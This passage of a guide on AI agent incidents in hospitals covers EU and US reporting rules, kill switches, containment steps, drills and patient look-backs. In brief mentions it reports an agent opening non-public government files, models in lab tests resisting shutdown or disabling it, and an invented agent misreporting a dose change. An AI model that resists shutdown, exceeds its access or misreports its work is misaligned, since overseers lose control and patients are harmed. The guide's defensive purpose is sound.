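The EU AI Act's 15-day reporting deadline can start when the provider or, where applicable, the hospital becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that waits ten days to tell the provider may therefore leave it only five days to report. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a report template for these incidents. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft interprets the hospital's duty to tell the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours. The Act also lets the provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which is sensible because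 the cause is rarely clear in the first two weeks.

No deadline helps while nobody knows about the event. An example is the breach of an Australian government network that, as Bettelheim describes it, held information on the country's universal health programme. The timeline has three dates:

- 18 June 2026: an OpenAI agent opened non-public files.
- August 2026: OpenAI learned of it.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI told the Australian government.

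The government learned of the event 84 days after it happened. The company took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened only the second delay. If an outsider's agent opens a hospital's files, the hospital may have no contract with the agent's maker, so it can't count on the maker to notify it and has to watch its own access logs.

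### The postponed EU duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

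The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, and the most natural reading is that reporting will start in practice on the later dates. A vendor that wants to be safe could report serious incidents now.

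Many agents may stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. The rules will cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, which could matter for public hospitals. An agent that a private hospital installs in 2026 and never significantly redesigns could run for years without an Article 73 report. Since vendors update agents often, coverage will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

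For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only infringements of fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing. If such a device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under the older medical device rules. This avoids double reporting, but it also means the AI Act won't produce a unified record of the physical harm done by AI in hospitals.

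### Agents outside the rules

Suppose a scheduling agent in a US hospital cancels a patient's chemotherapy by mistake, nobody notices for five weeks, and the cancer spreads. The agent disclosed nothing, so there is no privacy breach. It only books appointments, so it probably isn't a medical device. The EU's AI Act doesn't list ordinary scheduling as a high-risk use. Of the rules in the table, only the English one clearly covers this event, because it applies to patient-safety events whatever their cause. Some US states require hospitals to report certain serious harm, but a hospital might report a delay in treatment without mentioning the agent. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative and documentation tools are outside the FDA's authority and may not be federally regulated at all.

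Problems with the renewal agent could go unreported under the device rules for several reasons. The FDA may not treat the agent as a device, judging by the agency's hands-off approach in Utah. Even if it did, its reporting requirement for hospitals and outpatient facilities excludes physicians' offices, where many renewals take place. Hospitals also don't have to report a malfunction that hasn't yet killed or seriously injured anyone. The manufacturer does, but it can report only the malfunctions it hears about.

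Conteh and colleagues describe how US authorities divide oversight of hospital AI. The FDA reviews devices, a health IT office certifies record systems, Medicare's administrators set conditions for payment, federal privacy law protects data, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims. No single body has authority over a tool from approval to retirement, so during an incident the hospital has to work out which authorities might want to know.

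When no rule requires a report, a hospital can still make one voluntarily. It can report product problems to MedWatch, and it can report events to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse them. Federal law protects much of what hospitals send these organisations from use in court. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further legal protection for sharing information about AI events, because fear of lawsuits discourages candour.

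The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations. The pooled data can reveal trends faster than one hospital's data could. A similar registry for agents could show within days that a release was changing doses at several sites.

Until one exists, the vendor may be the only party that knows which other hospitals run the faulty release. It also has a commercial reason to keep quiet until it is sure of the cause. The hospital's contract can require the vendor to warn other customers within a day of any Level 4 or 5 event, without naming the hospital that reported it.

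## Stopping the agent while care continues

When the community pharmacist phones on Saturday evening about a doubled dose, the on-call hospital pharmacist knows only that one prescription is wrong. An update, a bad setting or a hostile message could have caused it, and it may take days to find out which. Containment means stopping the deviation from spreading before anyone knows its cause. The hospital has to decide how much of the agent to switch off and how staff will do its work in the meantime.

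A rough calculation shows why the pharmacist shouldn't wait for the cause. If the invented renewal agent is faulty, ten of its 2,000 daily renewals have the wrong dose, so stopping it delays 200 renewals for every wrong dose prevented. If p is the probability that the agent is faulty, stopping it is worthwhile when:

p × harm of one wrong dose > 200 × harm of one delayed renewal

If clinicians consider one wrong dose as bad as 4,000 short delays, the pharmacist should stop the agent once she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is faulty. A credible report that the agent changed a dose, which it must never do, puts the chance far above 5%. Another hour of investigation might raise her estimate from 60% to 90%, but she would stop the agent either way.

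Security agencies recommend similar priorities for agents in general. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents in May with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TinyFish, a technology vendor, quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A hospital also has to consider the harm that delayed care can cause patients.

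### Containment steps, from cheapest to most expensive

The costs in this table are for the invented hospital.

| Step | What it does | Evidence that justifies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one permission | Blocks one kind of action or record | Every known deviation uses that permission, and the EHR can block it | Almost none if the agent's task doesn't need it |
| Switch to drafts | Lets the agent prepare renewals that a clinician must accept | Reviewers can see the error on their screens and have time to look | About 17 staff hours a day |
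| Suspend the agent | Stops all its work | One credible report of possible serious harm, and no cheaper step is sure to prevent it | 100 staff hours a day |
| Revoke its credentials | Disables its logins and messaging accounts | It acts after suspension, it has read hostile text, or nobody can confirm that it has stopped | 100 staff hours a day, plus the time to set up new credentials |
| Shut down every agent on the same model | Stops agents that may share the fault | A second agent shows the same fault, or the model's provider confirms one | About 210 staff hours a day |

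Staff should take the least disruptive of these steps that they are sure will stop the harm, and suspend the agent if they aren't sure. They don't have to try the steps in order.

Removing one permission would work for the agent that opened psychiatric notes, because it doesn't need them to renew prescriptions. It wouldn't work in the case of the changed doses, because the invented hospital's EHR can't block dose edits without also blocking renewals.

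Switching to drafts keeps the agent useful, but it contains the fault only if reviewers catch the errors, and clinicians often miss them. The hospital can check whether the review is working by counting rejected drafts. If the agent still alters ten doses a day, reviewers should reject about ten drafts a day. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a rejection rate near zero may mean reviewers are approving everything automatically. Drafts work better when the error is obvious on the screen, or once staff know what to look for.

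Suspension usually works through the agent's own platform, so it fails if the platform doesn't carry out the command. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't depend on the platform, because the EHR then rejects whatever the agent sends. Stopping the agent also shouldn't depend on the model following an instruction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *من يحمي المريض... حين يرفض الذكاء الاصطناعي أوامر الطبيب؟* describes laboratory tests in which some models kept working after a person intervened, or tried to disable the mechanism for shutting them down. The IT team should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, so the audit log still links to it.

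Shutting down every agent on one model needs stronger evidence than stopping one, because it also stops agents that may be working well. The changed doses alone wouldn't justify it if the vendor had updated only the renewal agent's code. If the model itself had changed that week, the hospital should check its other agents on that model the same night.

A hospital may also lose all these agents without choosing to. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) describes a stalled US bill that would require the largest AI developers to build a way to shut down their systems quickly and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, security executives advise organisations to list which processes depend on which model, prepare a fallback for the most important processes, and avoid relying on one provider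 where possible. A second provider helps only if the hospital has already tested the agent on that provider's model. Otherwise, the hospital would be launching an untested agent during an emergency.

### What a kill switch has to reach

A kill switch is a control that stops an agent from acting at once. In practice, the agent's work is spread over several systems, and a button that halts only one of them can leave the rest running:

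- Queued tasks. If the renewal agent is two hours behind, about 170 requests are waiting. A switch that only blocks new requests lets the agent finish them.
- Scheduled jobs. A maintenance job may restart the agent at 2 a.m., or reminders that the agent set up last week may go out on Monday.
- Other agents. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a chain in which one agent's recommendation goes to a scheduling agent and then to an agent that asks an insurer for approval. Each agent treats what it receives as correct, so the later ones can keep acting on an error after the first one stops.
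- The vendor's copy. An agent on the vendor's servers may be able to text patients through the vendor's own phone service without touching the EHR.
- Open sessions. Software often logs in once and receives a digital token that stays valid for a set time, sometimes an hour. Disabling the account may not cancel the token.

The safest place to stop the agent is the integration layer, where its actions enter the hospital's systems. This layer can start rejecting everything from the agent's login within seconds, including queued work and requests with a valid token. The technical owner can then suspend the agent on its platform, cancel its scheduled jobs, and tell the vendor to cut off its messaging account. These steps do not recall prescriptions that have already reached a pharmacy.

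Someone also has to check that the agent has stopped, because a "paused" label on the vendor's screen isn't enough. The technical owner can send a renewal request for a fictitious patient and confirm that it reaches a clinic's queue, then look for anything the agent did after it was supposed to stop.

Health systems with many agents may struggle to trace these connections. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore in New York, asks how multiple agents will communicate and what will coordinate them. He also thinks healthcare organisations are much better at adding technology than at removing it. Before launch, the inventory entry for each agent should list the systems and agents that receive its work, because nobody will have time to trace them during an incident.

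### When the stop itself causes harm

Stopping an agent can leave its work half finished. If the renewal agent cancels the old prescription and the pharmacist stops it before it writes the new one, the patient has no prescription. A scheduling agent might release a patient's chemotherapy slot and be stopped before booking the next one. In both cases, the patient may already have a message confirming that everything is arranged.

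The risk of interrupting a task depends on how long the task takes. In the invented trace, a renewal took eight seconds, so at 2,000 renewals a day, about one stop in six would interrupt one. Requests to insurers stay open much longer. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* cites a US rule that gives certain insurers up to 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days for standard ones. If an agent submits 100 standard requests a day and each takes the full seven days, about 700 are open when it stops. Insurers will keep replying, and nobody will read the replies unless the fallback workflow assigns someone to do it.

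Developers can reduce this harm by having the agent write the new prescription before cancelling the old one, or make both changes in a single step that either succeeds or fails as a whole. The kill switch can also have two settings. One blocks every action immediately, and the other lets the agent finish current tasks but take no new ones. The immediate setting is right when the agent is getting doses wrong, since each task it finishes could add another wrong dose. The slower setting suits a planned stop, or a fault that affects only new requests.

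*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* compares kill switches with an aircraft's autopilot, which disengages when the aircraft leaves its safe operating range and explicitly returns control to the pilot. A hospital agent needs a similar handover. When it stops, a named person should receive a list of every open task, with the patient, the last completed action and the next one due. The hospital has to keep that list outside the agent's platform, or staff may lose access to it when the agent stops.

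Some hospitals already make similar arrangements for wider outages. Parkview Health (2025) announced an isolated, read-only copy of its patient records that clinicians can use during an outage. Making an hourly copy of each agent's open tasks would be a much smaller project.

### What health systems now require

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. UCHealth requires an immediate kill switch and live performance dashboards for its agents, according to *Kill switches, guardrails*.

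*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends deciding four things for each agent: what makes it pause automatically, who may pause and resume it, what the fallback workflow is, and how often staff test the pause switch. For example, an agent that handles insurance requests might pause if one insurer's approval rate moves far from normal. Clinical and informatics staff should set these triggers together instead of leaving them to the vendor.

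The chapter requires a kill switch for agents that place orders, change medication or problem lists, or submit insurance requests. It recommends one for agents that draft patient messages or send messages to clinical queues, and doesn't require one for agents that only read the EHR. That exemption is too generous, because an agent that reads 620 psychiatric histories without needing them can cause a privacy incident. The hospital can easily add a switch by giving the agent its own login.

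The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) set out plans for playbooks covering AI incident response and recovery. The council's 2026 governance guide includes a playbook template and a technical reference on agents. A hospital still has to add its own logins, phone numbers and staff to any template.

Tested off switches for agents seem to be rare. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, found that 79% of their organisations lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has a reason to publicise that gap, and the figure isn't specific to hospitals. Some of those organisations may have a working switch that nobody has tried. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests that this is common, because most commercial vendors offer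 a way to pause their products, but institutions haven't worked out when and how to use it.

Health systems disagree about whether to use narrow agents that do one task or broader ones with more freedom. In *Kill switches, guardrails*, Lee Schwamm of Yale New Haven Health sees the greatest opportunity in agents that deliver care to patients, but considers unsettled liability and unexpected actions by agents major barriers. Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag Health System in California, which hadn't deployed agents, doubted that the oversight needed for full deployment was widely in place yet. Omkar Kulkarni of Children's Hospital Los Angeles would start with internal agents that help staff with administrative tasks.

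Narrow agents are easier to contain. Jeff Gautney of Rush told Becker's Hospital Review that contained models, which follow a protocol and produce consistent output, are easier to monitor than patient-facing tools that keep learning. When a narrow agent stops, staff also have only one job to take over. But many narrow agents can pass errors to each other, and if they all run on one model, a fault in that model can stop them all. A broad agent is acceptable for containment if the hospital can remove each of its permissions separately. If staff can only shut off the whole agent, they will hesitate to stop a dangerous task because they would lose the useful ones too.

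### Building containment into the agent

An agent could also detect and contain its own incidents. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on agents outside healthcare.

In AIR, a developer writes rules in plain language. Each rule has a trigger (the tool whose use activates the rule), a check (what counts as an incident), and a remedy (what to do about it). For example, one rule applies when an agent runs code. The check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

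After each tool call, the agent itself runs the relevant checks. If it finds an incident, it follows the remedy, ends its original task, and then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 for three kinds of agent. One wrote and ran code, one performed household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. Many of the tasks were deliberately risky, such as pouring a drink on a television or following a phishing email's instructions. People judged whether an incident had happened and whether the response had worked. The table totals the results across the risk categories.

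| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | New rule prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that could be repaired | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The system raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent failed to complete 27 of the 35 for other reasons. With only 50 household tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and at that rate the renewal agent would wrongly interrupt itself 120 times a day.

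AIR was fast by the standards of hospital incident response. On average, the agents took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to respond. The checks made safe tasks take at least 40% longer, but that delay wouldn't matter for a renewal that takes eight seconds.

The new rules also reduced repeated incidents. Over three runs of the same 100 household tasks, incidents fell from 67 to 5, then 2. Over three runs of 100 coding tasks, they fell from 54 to 6, then 0. These results show that the agents could avoid repeating mistakes, but not whether they could avoid new ones.

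Repair was impossible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, and those 18 accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. An agent can't recover a file it has permanently deleted or take back data it has posted online. A prescription is similarly hard to recall once the pharmacy has it. AIR checks for incidents after each action, so a rule on changed doses might detect the error half a minute after the prescription had left the hospital. The fixed rule in the integration layer would block the prescription before it left.

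The main objection to AIR is that a faulty agent may be unable to recognise its own fault. In the experiments, the danger came from the task, the agent's judgement was intact, and a developer had written rules for the kinds of risk in the test. In the invented hospital, the update damaged the agent's judgement, and the agent wrote "Dose unchanged" and then changed the dose. If AIR relied on the same agent to check whether the dose had changed, the agent could well repeat the mistake. A check that catches 95% of errors would cut ten wrong doses a day to one every two days, but if the update also broke the check, all ten would go out.

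One of the paper's tests supports part of this objection. When Xiao and colleagues removed the remedies that people had written in advance and let the agents work out their own, successful repairs fell from 98% to 77% for the browser agent and from 92% to 81% for the household agent. (The household agent's category counts come to 94%, not the 92% reported in this test.)

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest that the agent pass cases to a person when its confidence is low. That would help with cases the agent finds difficult, but the renewal agent might be confident that the dose hadn't changed. The rules that AIR writes for itself also change what the agent may do, so each one should need the clinical owner's approval, like any other change to the agent's configured behaviour.

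A hospital could still use something like AIR as a fast extra safeguard against errors that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as a misleading message to a patient. The kill switch and the most important checks should stay outside the agent.

### How much work the staff can take over

In this invented example, the renewal agent handles 2,000 prescriptions a day, and a clinician needs three minutes to renew one by hand. Stopping the agent adds 2,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 100 hours of work a day, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts, on top of the requests the agent already passes to clinicians.

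Few hospitals have a dozen spare clinicians, but many renewals can wait. The clinical owner can divide them into groups before launch:

- Same day: 300 renewals, or 15 hours of work. These patients have almost run out of tablets or take a medicine that is dangerous to miss, such as insulin, a blood thinner or an epilepsy drug.
- Within two more days: 700 renewals, or 35 hours. These patients have several days of tablets left.
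- Within seven more days: 1,000 renewals, or 50 hours. These patients have more than a week's supply.

If the clinics can find 40 staff hours a day, they can meet all three deadlines for a week. By the end of the seventh day, they must have finished seven days of urgent renewals (105 hours) and five days of the middle group (175 hours), which takes all 280 available hours. On the eighth day, the first renewals with long deadlines come due, and the clinics fall behind.

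| Staff hours available each day | Days the clinics can meet every deadline |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 7 |
| 60 | 10 |
| 80 | 21 |
| 100 | No limit |

The hospital can compare these numbers with how long it expects an investigation to take. If the vendor needs ten days to find and fix a fault, 40 hours a day won't be enough, and the hospital should arrange temporary staff or ask which other work could stop. It also needs staff for weekends. If it stopped the agent on a Saturday evening, the 300 urgent renewals on Sunday would take two people a full shift each.

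The calculation also assumes that urgent renewals are easy to identify. If staff have to open each chart to see how many tablets are left, they have done much of the work of renewing the prescription. The hospital has to be able to sort renewals by urgency without the agent. A simple EHR report can list each patient's medicine and the date their supply should run out, and the hospital can test it before launch.

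Some tasks will need the same staff. Pharmacists who are renewing prescriptions can't also phone patients who received wrong doses. If the hospital shuts down every agent on the model, staff may also have to take over 1,500 scheduling changes a day at four minutes each, and 300 home-monitoring readings at two minutes each. That adds 110 hours, for a total of 210. The readings need the fewest hours but should come first, because a dangerous blood pressure can't wait until tomorrow.

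Staffing plans also go out of date if the hospital cuts staff after deploying the agent. Soha's *Bệnh viện Mỹ sa thải y tá theo dõi nhịp tim* relays a report that Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, plans to cut dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms and to use automated monitoring instead. The hospital's spokesperson said the change would bring vital information straight to the bedside. If the software failed, nurses would have to take over the technicians' work while still caring for their own patients.

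People can also lose the skill of doing the agent's work manually. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement as they use more AI. To keep staff in practice, the hospital could send 2% of the renewal agent's requests to clinics for manual renewal every day. That is 40 renewals and two hours of work a day across the organisation, and staff could also use them to check the estimate of three minutes per renewal.

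### Rehearsing a stop

Hospitals have little direct evidence on how to rehearse stopping an agent, so they have to learn from cyberattacks and EHR outages. The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care* describes the aftermath of an attack on Ascension, a large US health system. Clinicians in three states reported delayed or lost lab results, medication errors and missing safety checks over several weeks. An associate chief pharmacy officer at another health system thought nobody was fully prepared for such a long disruption. These accounts show that a fallback that works for a day may fail over several weeks, though they don't measure how much harm the outage caused.

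A senior executive at Erlanger Health System in Tennessee told Becker's Hospital Review (2026) that staff must practise downtime procedures before an event. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about security threats, highlights findings that cyber and physical security teams coordinate poorly, and the need for joint exercises followed by structured reports. An agent incident would also require patient-safety and security staff to work together, so they should practise together. None of this proves that drills reduce harm to patients.

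The hypothetical drill below uses a test copy of the EHR and fictitious patients. Staff know that a drill will happen that month, but not when. A coordinator plants the events and records the times.

| Time | Planted event | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A caller reports a doubled dose | The agent can't write to the EHR by minute 10 |
| 15 minutes | A scheduled job tries to restart the agent | The agent stays off |
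| 20 minutes | Ten requests are waiting, one from a patient with a day's insulin left | A clinician has the insulin request by minute 30 and the others by minute 60 |
| 30 minutes | The vendor's copy texts a test patient | Staff disable its messaging account by minute 45 |
| 40 minutes | A chart shows a cancelled prescription and no replacement | Staff find and restore it by minute 70 |
| 50 minutes | The clinical owner doesn't answer the phone | The deputy accepts the call by minute 60 |
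| Next working day | A clinic receives 30 renewals with different deadlines | Staff finish the urgent ones that day and average three minutes for each renewal |

The hospital should base the pass marks on the harm a delay would cause. Ten minutes is adequate for the renewal agent, which would write an average of 0.07 wrong doses in that time. It would be far too long for the phone agent that gives patients the wrong fasting instructions.

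The manual renewals are the easiest part of the drill to skip, but timing them may change the plan most. If staff average five minutes per renewal instead of three, stopping the agent creates 167 hours of work a day, and every figure in the fallback plan is too low.

A single successful drill is weak evidence that the switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of passing one test, and it would take 14 tests for its chance of passing them all to fall below 5%. The technical owner can automate a weekly test of the switch on a copy of the agent, while the full drill with staff happens once or twice a year.

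*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* identifies two failures that these exercises can expose: the pause doesn't reach every part of the system, or the fallback depends on a role the hospital doesn't staff properly on nights and weekends. Other likely failures are more mundane. The on-call pharmacist's access to the stop control may have expired, or the control may require a code sent to the technical owner's phone. A clinic's form for manual renewals may be out of date. A team may also pass because the one person who understands the agent happened to be on duty, so the coordinator should sometimes tell that person to stay silent.

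After the drill, the hospital should assign someone to fix each failure and set a date to repeat that part of the drill. If staff couldn't stop the agent or find the insulin request, the hospital should keep the agent off, or limit it to drafts that clinicians check, until staff can do both.

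## Repairing the harm, finding the cause and deciding on a restart

The renewal agent is off, so it won't cause any more wrong doses, but patients who were already prescribed one are still taking it. The hospital has to save the evidence first, because correcting even one prescription starts to change it. Then it has to find and treat the affected patients, tell them what happened, and correct their records before it looks for the cause, fixes it, and decides whether the agent should run again.

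### Saving the evidence

When a clinician corrects a dose, the chart and the pharmacy's record both change, so the technical owner should first export the agent's traces, its settings, and the affected prescriptions with their earlier versions. The owner should also note who copied what and when. This takes minutes and needn't delay a call to a patient on warfarin.

Some of the evidence is outside the hospital. The label on the patient's bottle may be the best proof of what the pharmacy dispensed, so whoever calls the patient should ask them to keep it. The vendor should also keep release 4.3 and the AI model behind it in working order, because investigators will want to rerun the case. Model providers withdraw old models, so a rerun may no longer be possible if the hospital waits three months to ask.

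### Finding every affected patient

A look-back is a search through the agent's past actions for every patient its fault may have affected. Health services have long run look-backs for other hazards. HSE's *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), from Ireland's public health service, sets out four steps: a preliminary assessment, a risk assessment, an audit and a recall of patients. According to HSE's *Look-back Review Guideline Process Checklist*, a senior officer commissions the review. Once experts have assessed the risk, an incident management team decides whether to go on to the audit and recall.

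The HSE warns against launching a review lightly. Some reviews are small. RTÉ reported that one Irish review of surgery, set up in September 2023, covered 91 patients and found that 29 needed no follow-up. Software errors can affect far more people. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) lists a breast-screening failure that affected 122,000 women and a coding error in QRisk2, a heart-risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people.

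Auditing an agent's work may take only a few minutes of computer time, but recalling patients frightens them and fills clinics as much as ever. The hospital can therefore start the audit on the first evening and take more time to decide which patients to recall.

For the hypothetical renewal agent, the search covers the 14,000 renewals made in the seven days from release 4.3's first action to the confirmed stop. A reviewer needs five minutes to read a chart.

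| What the hospital can search by | Charts to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login only | 14,000 | 1,170 |
| Patients who also have a stopped prescription for the same medicine at another dose | 1,400 | 117 |
| Traces that show a different daily dose before and after | 70 | 6 |

One person can finish the last search in a day, while the first would take ten people about 15 working days. The search by stopped prescriptions is possible only once somebody suspects the cause, and it would miss any error outside that group.

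A hospital that can run only the first search could text all 14,000 patients that evening and ask them to compare the new label with the old one. If half of them did, they would find about 35 of the 70 wrong doses within a day. If 1% of the renewals had changed the tablet strength for a good reason, such as a shortage, about 70 more patients would call, but all 105 calls would take only about nine hours at five minutes each.

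The release that changed the 70 doses might also have caused other errors in the remaining 13,930 renewals, such as renewing a medicine that a doctor had stopped or skipping a kidney test. Each kind of error needs its own search. A random sample is a poor substitute. If a fault affected 1% of the remaining charts, or about 139 patients, a random sample of 300 charts would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.99^300).

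The look-back also has to cover things the agent should have done and didn't. In 2025 the NHS in England disclosed that 5,261 people had not been invited to routine screening because of an error going back to 2008. Their family practices hadn't completed their registrations, so their details never reached the screening systems (Digital Health, *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight*, 2025). In October 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body urged hospitals, in a notice on its *News, events and blog* page, to check whether the national referral system was dropping patients from their worklists without warning.

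To find patients whose requests went unanswered, the hospital has to start from the requests, because those patients can't be found by reading what the agent wrote. If patients sent 19,473 renewal requests in a week, and the traces show 14,000 renewals and 5,460 hand-overs, 13 patients are still waiting for an answer.

Free text is harder to search than doses. A language model could read 14,000 messages to patients overnight, but *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cautions that language models on their own are unlikely to identify adverse events correctly, because such events are uncommon. A hospital could reasonably use a model to choose which messages people read first, and have people read a random sample of the rest.

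### Treating and telling patients

NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) makes limiting harm the main purpose of a recall. The provider has to find out whether and how each patient was affected, then offer information, treatment and support. According to NHS England's *Recall Framework* page, stakeholders drafted the framework after an inquiry into the surgeon Ian Paterson found that recalls paid too little attention to patients' needs.

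The order of the calls should follow the danger to each patient. In the invented case, the pharmacies' dispensing records divide the 70 patients like this:

| Where the wrong tablets are | Patients | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is taking a high-risk drug such as warfarin | 5 | Call tonight and arrange a blood test or hospital visit |
| Patient is taking another drug | 26 | Call within a day, ask about symptoms, arrange tests if needed |
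| Patient has collected the tablets but not started them | 21 | Call within a day and replace the tablets |
| Tablets are still at the pharmacy | 18 | Pharmacy replaces them; clinic calls the patient |

At 15 minutes each, the calls take about 18 hours, three times as long as reading the charts. A clinician has to decide how to correct each dose. Some of the wrong doses will be too low, and a patient taking half her usual dose of epilepsy medicine may be in more danger than one taking double her usual dose of blood-pressure medicine. With some drugs, suddenly returning to the old dose can also cause symptoms.

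HSE (2022) tells staff to follow its open disclosure policy during a look-back. HSE's *Incident Management Framework* (2020) describes an apology as "a genuine expression of being sorry for what has happened". Someone calling an affected patient might begin: "Last Tuesday, the software that renews prescriptions for this clinic sent your pharmacy 20-milligram lisinopril tablets instead of 10. I'm sorry. I'd like to ask how you've been feeling, and then tell you what to take tonight."

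Mentioning the software helps, because a patient who hears only about "a prescribing error" will probably blame her doctor and won't think of the agent if something else looks wrong. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the caller shouldn't guess at it, but can promise a second call by a particular date. A person should make these calls, since an automated caller can't judge whether a patient on warfarin sounds confused.

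A short call to the 18 patients who never received the tablets will probably cause them less worry than hearing nothing, because they may see two prescriptions on the patient portal and wonder which is right.

The team also needs scripts, a call log and letters before it starts. HSE's template for look-back reports includes all three. The *Lookback* page from Australia's Clinical Excellence Commission has a sample letter that a health service can adapt. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) announced that everyone affected by missed screening would get a letter. A letter is too slow for someone on twice the right dose of warfarin, but it is a useful record after the call.

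NHS England's *Paediatric Hearing Services Improvement Programme* says that recalls can distress families and staff. It recommends emotional support for both, as well as help with transport and language. A pharmacist who handed over a doubled dose may also need emotional support.

### Correcting the record without erasing it

Deleting the wrong prescription from the chart would destroy evidence and mislead the next doctor. If patient 4471 faints in April, her doctor needs to know that she took a double dose for six days in March.

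The clinician should instead mark the 20-milligram order as an error, write a new order for 10 milligrams, and add a dated note on what the patient took and for how long. The EHR keeps the old version but no longer shows it as a current or past treatment. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that US privacy law gives patients the right to request corrections to their records. The hospital therefore also needs someone to answer patients who find a mistake before staff do.

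In the invented case, a careless correction could make the fault worse. Release 4.3 seems to copy doses from stopped prescriptions. If staff only stop the 20-milligram order, the patient's list will contain two stopped orders at the wrong dose for the agent to copy. Staff can instead mark the order with FHIR's separate status for entries made in error, and the hospital can prevent the agent from reading orders with that status.

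### Following an error into other systems

By the time someone corrects the chart, the wrong dose may already be in a visit summary, a cardiologist's letter and the pharmacy's refill system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracing an AI error through five stages: the original weakness, the AI's output, what staff did with it, the decision that followed and any harm. Staff can check at each stage whether the error stopped there. In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes.

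For patient 4471, the search could go like this:

1. The integration layer's outgoing messages show which systems received the order: the pharmacy, the insurer and the home-monitoring agent.
2. A text search finds "lisinopril 20" in anything that staff or software wrote in her chart after the renewal, including a letter to a cardiologist.
3. Staff add a correction to each note without rewriting it, and send the correction to everyone outside who received the error.
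4. Each recipient confirms the change. The pharmacy also cancels any remaining refills.
5. Someone checks the chart again after the next refill.

The last check matters because errors can come back. If the pharmacy's old record still lists 20 milligrams, the EHR may import it at her next visit, and a nurse trying to be careful may change the correct dose to match.

### The patient invited to diabetic screening

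In London, a wrong entry in a patient's record led to an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, interviewed the patient, a healthy man in his twenties who didn't have diabetes. The day after he received the invitation, a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test he had already booked, and they looked through his record together.

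They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps family practices process incoming documents. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with a list of medicines and doses. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital" and gave its address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Annie only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review, so it is less independent than the hypothetical renewal agent. An NHS representative told Nolan that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He called it a one-off human error. The false entry presumably led to the invitation.

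"Human error" may accurately describe the last step, but it leaves most of the event unexplained, including why the tool produced a record with an invented address and why the reviewer could so easily save the uncorrected version. The address reads like sample text, so a test document might have got into the system, though that is a guess. It is also unclear whether anyone searched for "Health City" in other patients' records. Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions, and no official investigation appears to have been published.

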